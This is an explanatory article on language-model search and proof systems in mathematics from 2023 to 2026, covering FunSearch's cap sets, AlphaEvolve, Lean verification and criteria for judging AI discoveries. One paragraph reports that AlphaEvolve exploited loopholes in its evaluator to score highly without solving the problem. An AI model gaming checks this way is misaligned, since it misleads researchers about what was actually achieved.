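# Mathematical results from language-model search and proof systems, 2023–2026

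## How language models are combined with search and proof checking

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a mathematical question, it can write a computer program, a proof or a plan for solving the problem, and since 2023 researchers have used such output to find new mathematics. The early results were modest, such as sets of points slightly larger than the best ones on record. By November 2026 the results included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. In most of this work, another part of the system tests what the model writes, and the available test largely determines which problems the system can attack. Whether any of the results matches the advance that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught game program, made in chess and Go depends on how novel and significant the result is, and on whether people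 could have reached it with comparable effort.

### Why the output needs a check

Language models produce fluent text whether or not its content is true. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described such plausible errors as an obstacle to using the models in science in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. These errors are especially harmful in mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a long proof and usually looks much like the correct steps around it. Researchers can compare a model's answer to an exam problem with a known solution, but open problems have no known solutions. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that this method helps little when there is no reference solution.

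An automatic check helps because solutions to many problems are much easier to check than to find. If the check is fast and reliable, a system can generate many candidates, discard nearly all of them and keep those that pass. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, drew about a million samples from a fairly ordinary model to get its results.

### Programs scored by an evaluator

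One way to check a model's output automatically is to have the model write programs and score what they build. The researcher provides a starting program, which can be trivial, and an evaluator, a program that scores candidate answers. In a loop known as evolutionary program search, the system repeatedly puts a few of the best programs so far in a prompt, and the model writes a new variant. The evaluator runs the variant under time and memory limits, discards it if it crashes or builds something invalid, and otherwise records its score. At the end, the researcher has a program and the object it builds.

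Mathematicians call such an object a construction, meaning an explicit object whose properties anyone can check directly. One example is a cap set, which is a set of points with no three on a line. A small case uses the nine points (x, y) whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2, with coordinates added modulo 3, so that 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to (0, 0). The points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set. Three numbers chosen from 0 and 1 add up to 0 modulo 3 only if they are all equal, so three of these points can add up to (0, 0) only if they are all the same point.

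The evaluator for the cap set problem is a short program. For each pair of points in a proposed set, it computes the one point that would complete a line and checks that the set does not contain it. It then returns the size of the set. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. A computer can check all 130,816 pairs in that set almost instantly, while Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that there are around 3^1,600 possibilities to search.

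The method suits problems with a fast evaluator and a graded score, because it works by small improvements that a pass-or-fail result can't measure. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, on 67 problems, one of which was to find cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than the more obvious count of touching cylinders, because the distances reflect every small adjustment.

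The evaluator also has to be correct. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, if a problem requires a function to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests only a finite set of points, a search that rewards high scores will tend to find functions that are positive at those points but not between them.

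### Improving a bound and settling a question

The four points above show that the largest cap set in the nine-point grid has at least four members. Ruling out a cap set of five requires a proof, because finding more examples of cap sets cannot show that none has five members.

Suppose a cap set had five points. Each of the three horizontal rows is a line, so it contains at most two of the points, and the rows must contain two, two and one. Call the point that is alone in its row P. Four lines pass through P, and together they cover the whole grid. One of them is P's row, which contains none of the other four points, so those four lie on the remaining three lines. Two of them must therefore be on the same line through P. Together with P, they make three points on a line, which is not allowed in a cap set. The maximum is therefore four.

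Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions. Beyond that, they have proved lower and upper bounds. Finding a larger cap set raises the lower bound but doesn't change the upper bound. In other problems, a construction improves the upper bound instead. For example, Georgiev and colleagues studied a constant in an inequality about functions, which earlier work had placed between 1.28 and 1.50992. Each explicit function gives an upper bound on that constant, and a better function gives a lower one. Such improvements can continue for decades without anyone learning the exact value.

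A construction settles a question by itself only when it contradicts a conjecture. For example, a single arrangement of points can disprove a claim about all arrangements. In May 2026, a construction disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A construction meant to cover infinitely many cases needs a proof, because an evaluator can test only some of them. AlphaEvolve produced a method for building small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in three-dimensional grids whose side length is a prime number. The method was meant to work for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Georgiev and colleagues gave it to Deep Think, a Google model that reasons in ordinary language, which derived a proof and a formula for the sets' size. Another system, AlphaProof, converted the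 proof into a form that a computer could verify. In four dimensions, the argument involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

### Formal proofs checked by Lean

The computer verification in that project used Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and the non-profit Lean FRO now develops it. A person or machine writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the axioms and from theorems already proved. Most of those theorems come from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

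Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

```
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state that if *a* and *b* are odd natural numbers, their sum is even. The rest is the proof. Because *a* and *b* are odd, *a* equals 2*k* + 1 for some *k*, and *b* equals 2*m* + 1 for some *m*. The last line gives *k* + *m* + 1 as half of the sum, and `omega`, a built-in procedure for this kind of arithmetic, confirms that doubling it gives *a* + *b*. If the last line gave *k* + *m* instead, Lean would return an error.

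Commands such as `obtain` and `omega` are called tactics. After each one, Lean returns the remaining goals, which a model can use to choose the next tactic. Romera-Paredes and colleagues left theorem proving outside the scope of FunSearch, an evaluator loop, because they saw no way to score a half-finished proof meaningfully. In Lean, a system can instead search through sequences of tactics, as Hubert and colleagues did with AlphaProof.

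These systems usually take a formal statement and produce a Lean file that proves it. Some can start from a problem in ordinary language. *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026) describes how AxiomProver, a system from Axiom Math, received such a problem without its answer and returned a formal statement containing the formula it had worked out, along with a complete proof. Axiom's researchers chose the problem partly because they judged it within reach of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, as it then existed. The method works best where Mathlib already has the necessary definitions, since otherwise someone must write them first.

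### What a Lean check guarantees

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of who or what found the proof, or how.

Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and declare new axioms, so a reader should list the axioms a theorem depends on and confirm that only the three standard ones appear. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious code. For high-risk cases, it recommends comparator, a tool that builds the proof in isolation and checks it against a separately written copy of the statement.

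Software faults are a smaller worry. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean report success on theorems that had not gone through the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese theorem-proving model, relied on this bug. Running several independently written checkers on the same proof guards against faults in any one of them. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran both Lean's own kernel and a separately written one on that proof, and both accepted it.

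No checker can establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. Lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, give a very short example. The intended theorem is that every prime greater than 2 is odd. Now suppose the author writes the wrong condition:

```
theorem big_primes_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

Lean will accept a proof of a theorem that assumes a prime equal to 4, because no such prime exists and the theorem is therefore true whatever it concludes. The theorem's name still suggests the original result, so a reader who checks only that Lean reports no errors will be misled about what was proved.

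Some misstatements are easy to notice because they make a theorem false, so every attempt to prove it fails. In the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that ranges over Lean's natural numbers. These include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous because they can go unnoticed. Lean's conventions add to the risk, since for natural numbers 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also returns 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems from five widely used test collections and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, many of them for overlapping copies of the same problems, and in 398 cases the computer certified a defect such as a false or empty statement.

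An expert needs only a minute to read the statement of a theorem about familiar objects. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.

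The question itself may be unclear before anyone writes code. *Erdős problems* are questions posed by Paul Erdős and catalogued on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the website's wording was vague and Erdős's intention uncertain when AI systems began work on that problem. A Lean file may also prove something other than the paper's headline result. In a post on Xena, Buzzard counts around 38 such files among 290 that OpenAI published in October 2026, though OpenAI had not claimed that those files proved more.

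A Lean check also does not measure whether a theorem is valuable. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich observes that Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35 just as it would any other theorem.

### Proofs in ordinary language

A model can also write its argument in prose and formulas, as mathematicians do. It takes a question in plain words and produces text that reads like a research paper. This method suits almost any problem a person can state, including those whose concepts are missing from Mathlib, and mathematicians can learn from the result. The hard part is checking the argument, which can be done by people, by other models or by later formalizing it, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean.

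A proof system can repair errors that people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof drafted by ChatGPT that depended on the false assumption that a certain map never sends two inputs to the same output. When the human authors eventually noticed the error, they were puzzled, because Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, had already produced a complete Lean version. They translated the Lean code back into prose, found that it used a different map that worked, and adopted that map. Without a formal version, such errors can last until after publication. Three of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 without Lean code had to be withdrawn over a sign error.

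Formalization used to be too slow to serve as a routine check. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, estimates that formalizing the proof took about 20 work-years. Machines now do much of this work, a process called autoformalization. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The unit distance counterexample first appeared without Lean code, but Buzzard writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he heard of a formal version in under a week. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. One of those papers developed a method suggested by the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

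As a result, a team can now find an argument informally and formalize it afterwards, or publish the Lean code first and explain it later. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow observes that researchers have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before anyone has written a readable proof.

### Timeline, 2023–2026

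| Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | FunSearch builds larger cap sets | Romera-Paredes and colleagues |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Hubert and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Aristotle reaches gold-medal standard at the Olympiad using Lean | Lean FRO |
| November 2025 | AlphaEvolve improves the best known constructions for several of 67 problems | Georgiev and colleagues |
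| January 2026 | Erdős problem 728 becomes the first that mathematicians recognize as solved autonomously by AI, with no earlier solution found | *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* |
| Early 2026 | An amateur's work with ChatGPT solves Erdős problem 1196 | Simons Foundation |
| April 2026 | An OpenAI model finds a new proof about off-diagonal Ramsey numbers | Lean FRO |
| May 2026 | A counterexample refutes the unit distance conjecture | *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* |
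| May 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus proves results on nine Erdős problems | Lean FRO |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces progress on ten research-level problems | Lean FRO |
| 4 September 2026 | Anthropic announces a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem | Hales |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI announces a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with an external force can blow up | Hales |
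| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra helps to lower the bound on gaps between primes to 186 | Lean FRO |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases 722 mathematics papers at once | Xena |
| 20 November 2026 | Levent Alpöge releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude | Rubinstein |

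## Three criteria for a discovery leap: novelty, human-unreachability and significance

The comparison with AlphaZero refers to 2016 and 2017, when programs from Google DeepMind overtook the best Go players and the best chess software. The programs found moves that experts had overlooked, and professionals later changed how they played. Those events suggest what to look for in mathematics, although a theorem is harder to judge than a game.

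### What the game programs did

A very surprising move can still be within a person's reach. AlphaGo learned from thousands of expert games of Go and then by reinforcement learning against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* credits Move 37 in the second game with upending centuries of traditional wisdom, and gives it a one in 10,000 chance. According to Google Arts & Culture, that figure is AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move. Lee won the fourth game after playing Move 78, which Google DeepMind rates as equally unlikely.

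AlphaGo Zero, a later version, used no human games and began with random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned. A neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will win. A search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network's first suggestions. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the actual winner, which makes the next round of searches stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

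During training, the program rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and it eventually preferred variants that were previously unknown. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves more accurately, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a more general form of the method to chess, shogi and Go. Its program, AlphaZero, was given only the rules of each game. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialized processors generating games. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Computers had been beating the best human chess players since 1997, so beating Stockfish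 was stronger evidence than beating a person would have been. Stockfish relied on methods of searching and judging positions that experts had refined over several decades. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero did not win by calculating faster.

### What players learned from the programs

A strong move helps other players only if they can work out why it is strong. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts found in its own games but not in human games. They kept the concepts they could teach to another program, then tested them with four grandmasters. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

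All four scores rose, from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. The study was small, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. It also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so some of the gain may have come from practice alone.

In one of the puzzles the grandmasters learned from, the natural move for White is to develop a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, and in one line this lets White give up the queen for long-term pressure. Human players already use bishop moves to provoke pawn weaknesses, but Schut and colleagues suggest that the planned queen sacrifice may be new.

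Evidence from Go covers many more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Players also began to depart from previous games at an earlier move. The first move to do so was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's quality index before the programs arrived, but only about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

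Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from the program's first choice, so memorizing the programs' moves would explain only some of the improvement. The study was observational, so the evidence that AI caused the improvement is largely its timing.

### How mathematics differs from a game

Mathematicians have no agreed definition of a comparable leap in their own subject. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes ten criteria for a related question, whether a machine is making mathematical discoveries on its own. Even those are hard to apply. When three language models graded AlphaEvolve on the criterion of detecting novelty, one gave it a pass, one a partial pass and one a fail.

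The criteria of novelty, human-unreachability and significance come from games, where programs found ideas that were new, that strong players had long missed, and that players adopted once they had seen them. A mathematical result, or a body of results, counts as a discovery leap if it meets all three criteria.

The comparison has limits, because every game ends with a result, which AlphaZero recorded as 1, 0 or −1 and used to check its judgements. A proof checker can provide a similar signal once someone has stated a theorem, but not for choosing a theorem or inventing a definition. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* describes the problem of rewarding such work as still open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that a successful check also does not establish a proof's novelty or the human contribution to it.

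Mathematics also has no opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, which keeps the games at a useful level of difficulty. A mathematical system instead needs a supply of problems that are solvable but not too easy. Repeated games also allow players to be ranked, but a problem can be solved for the first time only once. The research group Epoch AI tests models on unsolved questions called FrontierMath: Open Problems. According to its *About FrontierMath*, the group retires a question once AI has solved it, since later solutions would not be new discoveries.

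Mathematicians want more from a problem than its answer. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) quotes Terence Tao's view that people usually pose problems in pure mathematics because the effort to solve them develops the field. Tao warns that a premature solution by AI alone could leave the field worse off, especially without openness about how it was produced.

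Language models also start with more human knowledge than AlphaZero, which was given only the rules. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* describes the mathematical equivalent of AlphaZero, a "MathZero" that would be given only the foundations and have to rediscover the rest. Language models are trained on much of the existing literature, which makes them more like AlphaGo. AlphaGo was trained on human games and still found Move 37, so training on human work doesn't by itself rule out a leap.

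### Novelty

A result is novel if neither the result nor its key idea was already in the literature. There are three grades:

- **Retrieval.** The system finds an existing proof, or a theorem that does most of the work, which people working on the problem had missed.
- **Recombination.** The system uses known tools, but in a combination that nobody had applied to the problem.
- **A new idea.** The system introduces a concept or method that the literature did not contain.

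A literature search can reveal that a model retrieved a proof from existing work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the collection, lists in advance what would weaken an AI solution, including heavy reliance on an overlooked result. To recognize a new combination, specialists have to compare it with earlier attempts. Earlier attempts at Erdős problem 1196, for example, began by translating the question into probability theory. ChatGPT worked with the original formulation, and its approach surprised specialists (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*).

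People disagree about whether recombination is novel enough. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, argued in August that AI had produced counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, but no substantial new theory. The overview in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) made a similar assessment in July. In the same source, Thomas Bloom, who sits on the collection's editorial board, describes mathematical knowledge as having grown in spikes, with gaps between them. He says AI has been good at filling those gaps and asks whether it can also push the outer boundary further out.

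A mathematical reason to rank new concepts higher is that they can bring many other proofs within reach. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps with ten choices at each. A blind search faces 10^20 possible sequences. If someone identifies the right halfway statement, two ten-step searches are enough, with only 2 × 10^10 sequences in total. Good definitions shorten proofs even more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* reports that the longest proof in Mathlib, about 600 lines in October 2025, would expand to about 10^104 if written out in basic Lean terms.

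Epoch AI, by contrast, holds that adapting known results in new ways "needs no caveat", because much of mathematical research does that. Schneier also accepts that noticing an unexpected connection is a form of creativity. AlphaZero's games support this view. Its bishop manoeuvre used a known trick for a new purpose, and a standard that excluded recombination would exclude some of what grandmasters learned from the program. A more reasonable standard would count a combination as novel when the connection was new to specialists, and keep the highest grade for new concepts and methods.

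### Human-unreachability

A result meets the human-unreachability criterion if people could not have found it with comparable effort and ordinary tools. The weakest evidence for this is that nobody had found it before, which is true of every new theorem. Stronger evidence is that capable people tried hard with ordinary tools and failed. The strongest evidence would be that people cannot follow the answer even after seeing it.

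Judging the middle case requires some record of human effort. Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed its first problems how many people had seriously attempted them, and the answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. It also asked how long the best-placed mathematician would have to work full time for an even chance of success. Those answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, though the mathematicians warned that they might be no better than noise. Even rough estimates are useful if people make them before seeing a solution, because a problem often looks easier afterwards.

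Some later findings count against human-unreachability. If people quickly improve on an AI result, or find it independently at about the same time, it was probably not far beyond them. For instance, while Epoch AI was assembling its collection, human mathematicians solved an open problem it had already accepted, so that problem was clearly within human reach.

A conventional solver that matches the result also weakens the claim of human-unreachability, because people can already use that solver. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that runs a search on a supercomputer for a month after a model has suggested the algorithm. Most open problems have never received that much computing power, so a success might be due more to the hardware than to the model. A fair comparison would give the conventional method similar computing power.

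It is harder to decide whether a result that people can understand afterwards was ever out of their reach. The unit distance counterexample used algebraic number theory, which people working on the problem had little reason to consider. Schneier thinks that an expert in that subject who had deliberately looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, which would mean that the result was within human reach.

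Finding an idea is much harder than following it. One grandmaster solved none of AlphaZero's puzzles at first, but solved 42% of a new set after studying its analysis. Go professionals had strong reasons to look for better moves, yet the quality of their play barely changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo. Choosing where to look is also part of solving a problem. Most mathematicians expected the unit distance conjecture to be true, so deciding to try to disprove it was itself one of the main obstacles.

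Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge may extend beyond what people knew, but is "not beyond human grasp". A result can count as human-unreachable even if people understand it afterwards, since requiring it to be incomprehensible would exclude AlphaZero's chess. The case for human-unreachability is weaker if the only obstacle was that specialists in two subjects had never shared what they knew, because one conversation might have been enough to reach the result.

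### Significance

A significant result is one that experts value in its own right and that others build on. People's opinions of a result's value can change once they know the answer, so ratings made beforehand are useful. Epoch AI sorts problems into four tiers by how much a solution would matter to mathematicians.

| Tier | What a solution would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | The problem is at least ten years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it, but no large research programme treats it as a priority | Improve a lower bound for certain Ramsey numbers |
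| Solid Result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were of this standard, but few people outside the subfield would take much notice | Construct certain surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major Advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would probably take the time to understand at least the outline | Find a degree-23 polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23 |
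| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it might be among the best results of the year | Find an algorithm that decides whether a knot's unknotting number is one |

When a problem could fit more than one tier, Epoch AI chooses the lower one. The first problem in the collection that AI solved was rated Moderately Interesting, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had predicted that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal and would probably raise new questions. The tier's definition requires a problem to be at least ten years old, but his conjecture came from a 2019 paper, so the tiers are evidently guides to expert judgement and not strict tests.

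The collection covers only part of mathematics, because a program must be able to check every solution. Dan Romik, another member of the editorial board, points out in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format, but a proof would not. The tier definitions are more widely useful because they classify a result by who would want to know about it, which makes sense for any theorem.

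The tiers rate a problem before anyone has solved it, so they cannot measure what the solution contributes. An important question may have a disappointing answer, such as one found by brute force. Bloom suggests asking whether the methods solve other problems and whether they change how people understand an area. He cites the unit distance counterexample, which has added deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, to combinatorialists' tools. Such effects can take years or decades to become clear. Shin and colleagues could study about five years of Go after AlphaGo's victory, but many of the mathematical results are less than a year old.

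Understanding also matters to significance. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, told Castelvecchi that people need to stay involved because the goal is to understand mathematical phenomena. A proof that nobody could follow would be the strongest evidence of human-unreachability, but mathematicians who share this view would value it less until someone explained it.

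## FunSearch: evolving programs that build cap sets

The cap set problem extends the nine-point grid to *n* dimensions, where each point has *n* coordinates and the same rule for lines applies to every coordinate. The largest cap set has 4 points in two dimensions, 9 in three, 20 in four, 45 in five and 112 in six. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch built one with 512.

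### Capacity

Mathematicians are usually more interested in how fast the maximum size grows with dimension than in its value in one dimension. Attaching every point of one cap set to every point of another always gives a larger cap set. The sizes multiply and the dimensions add. The four-point set therefore gives 16 points in four dimensions and 64 in six, a factor of 2 per dimension. The 112-point set in six dimensions gives a larger factor of 112^(1/6), or about 2.195.

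The capacity is the supremum of *c*ₙ^(1/*n*), where *c*ₙ is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions. It cannot exceed 3, because the whole grid has only 3^*n* points. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt lowered this upper bound to about 2.756 in 2017. Tyrrell (*New lower bounds for cap sets*, 2023) proved a lower bound of 2.2180 shortly before FunSearch appeared.

The 512-point set gives a factor of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is less than the 112-point set already gives, so it does not raise this lower bound by itself. FunSearch improved the capacity bound by searching for admissible sets, a different kind of object.

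### The skeleton and the priority function

A researcher writes most of the program by hand. For cap sets, this fixed part, or skeleton, ranks all the points in the grid and goes through them from the highest priority to the lowest. It keeps each point that does not complete a line with two points it has already kept. In simplified form:

```
def build_cap_set(n):
    cap = []
    for point in sorted(grid(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
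        if makes_no_line(point, cap):
            cap.append(point)
    return cap

def priority(point):
    return 0
```

The language model rewrites only the `priority` function. The skeleton rejects any point that would complete a line, so even a poor ranking produces a valid cap set, just one with a low score.

The starting version gives every point the same priority, so the skeleton takes the points in numerical order and keeps exactly those whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. There are 4 of these in two dimensions, 8 in three and 256 in eight. In two dimensions the ranking makes no difference, because every order ends with four points. In three dimensions a good ranking produces 9 points instead of 8. A function could always produce a largest possible cap set by ranking that set's members first, but it is hard to find such a function without knowing the set.

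### Prompts, islands and scores

The main experiments used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on a large amount of code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not train it further on their problems. Each prompt contains two earlier priority functions, labelled `priority_v0` and `priority_v1` in order of score, followed by the opening line of `priority_v2`, which the model completes. The evaluator runs the completed function inside the skeleton, with limits of 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory for cap sets, and records the size of the set.

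FunSearch keeps its programs in ten separate populations, called islands, so that several ideas can develop before they compete. A single population can fill up with variants of one mediocre idea. Both programs in a prompt come from the same island, and FunSearch adds the new program to that island. Every four hours, it clears the five islands whose best programs have the lowest scores and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

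Within an island, the system groups programs that have the same scores. It picks a group with score *s* with probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *T* falls steadily as programs accumulate and returns to its starting value after every 30,000 programs. As *T* falls, the search concentrates on the best programs, and each reset gives weaker ones more of a chance. Within a group, the system is more likely to pick shorter programs for a prompt.

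Large cap sets tend to be highly regular, so a short, readable program can describe them. Searching for programs also has an advantage over searching for points directly, because a small edit to a program can rearrange the entire set while preserving its regularity. A list of 512 points in eight dimensions contains 4,096 coordinates, and changing a few of them at random will usually create a line.

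### The 512-point set

Only four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points. FunSearch also found a set of 1,082 points in nine dimensions, the same size as the largest previously known.

The skeleton adds points in order of priority, so the order of the winning program's 512 points was meaningful. The first 128 had no zero coordinates, the next 256 had four non-zero coordinates each, and the last 128 had five. The code also compared the second coordinate with the eighth, the third with the seventh, and the fourth with the sixth. Romera-Paredes and colleagues called a matching pair a reflection and found that the first 128 points were exactly those with no zeros and at least two reflections. Each pair matches in half of the 256 points without zeros, independently of the other pairs, so 128 of them have at least two reflections.

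The researchers added conditions for the other 384 points and wrote out the whole set by hand. It closely resembled the Hill cap, the known 112-point set in six dimensions, which also combines points without zeros and points whose non-zero coordinates occupy allowed positions.

### Admissible sets and a new symmetry

An admissible set specifies how to combine small cap sets into a large one. It consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s, such as 022, 102 and 110. Each digit stands for one of three small cap sets, so each string describes a product of small sets, and the large cap set is the union of these products. All the strings have the same number of non-zero digits, but in different positions. Any three strings must also have a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in any order, or two 0s and one other digit. In the example, the middle digits are 2, 0 and 1. Mathematicians choose the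 small cap sets so that points from them can't add up to zero in such a position, which means no line can have one point in each of three products.

FunSearch first found a complete admissible set of 12-digit strings, meaning that each string has seven non-zero digits and the set covers every possible choice of positions for them. This raised the lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the program treated the 12 digits as four groups of three. Rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged. Fewer than 1% of the complete admissible sets of this size have that symmetry, but all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one.

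To make the pattern easier to see, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch again with a small penalty for ranking unusable strings highly. They then rewrote the skeleton to search only for symmetric sets. Counting rotations as the same leaves seven usable patterns for each group of three digits, instead of 27. For 24 digits, that gives about 5.8 million combinations instead of 282 billion, even before fixing the number of non-zero digits.

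The smaller search led to a set of 237,984 strings with 24 digits and a lower bound of 2.2202. The function that ranks these strings has fewer than 20 lines. About four-fifths of the total increase of 0.0022 came after people had recognized the symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the increase as the largest in 20 years, though it closed less than 0.5% of the gap to the upper bound.

### Which parts of the system mattered

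To test FunSearch's components, the researchers looked for a complete admissible set of 3,003 strings, each with 15 digits, ten of them non-zero. The full system succeeded in two of five runs, and a version with one earlier program in each prompt instead of two succeeded in one of five. FunSearch never succeeded with a single island, without the skeleton, or when every prompt contained only the starting program. Average scores fell furthest in the last two cases, but five runs per version are too few to rank the components precisely.

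StarCoder, a fairly weak open model with 15 billion parameters, did not find the complete set in five runs, but it beat the previous bound on the capacity. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also replaced the language model with random edits that they designed and tuned by hand. Even after more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 strings of the complete set, so the language model contributed something that random variation did not.

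For comparison with conventional software, the researchers used CP-SAT, a leading solver for problems with many yes-or-no constraints. They split each problem into 1,024 cases and ran the solver on each case for at least 50 hours.

| Method | 9 digits, 5 non-zero | 10, 6 | 11, 7 | 12, 7 | 15, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-SAT | Found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| FunSearch | Found | Found | Found | Found | Not found |
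| CP-SAT with Tyrrell's extra constraints | Found | Found | Found | Not found | Not found |
| FunSearch with the new symmetry | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found |

When it had no extra help, FunSearch clearly did better than the solver. The last two rows are a less even comparison because the solver did not receive the symmetry that reduced FunSearch's search. The experiment covered only admissible sets, so it does not show whether a conventional search with similar computing power could have found the 512-point cap set.

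A run on admissible sets with about two million samples would have cost an estimated $800–1,400. If cap set runs cost about the same, finding one 512-point set, which took 35 runs on average, would have cost roughly $28,000–49,000.

### Other problems and cheaper runs

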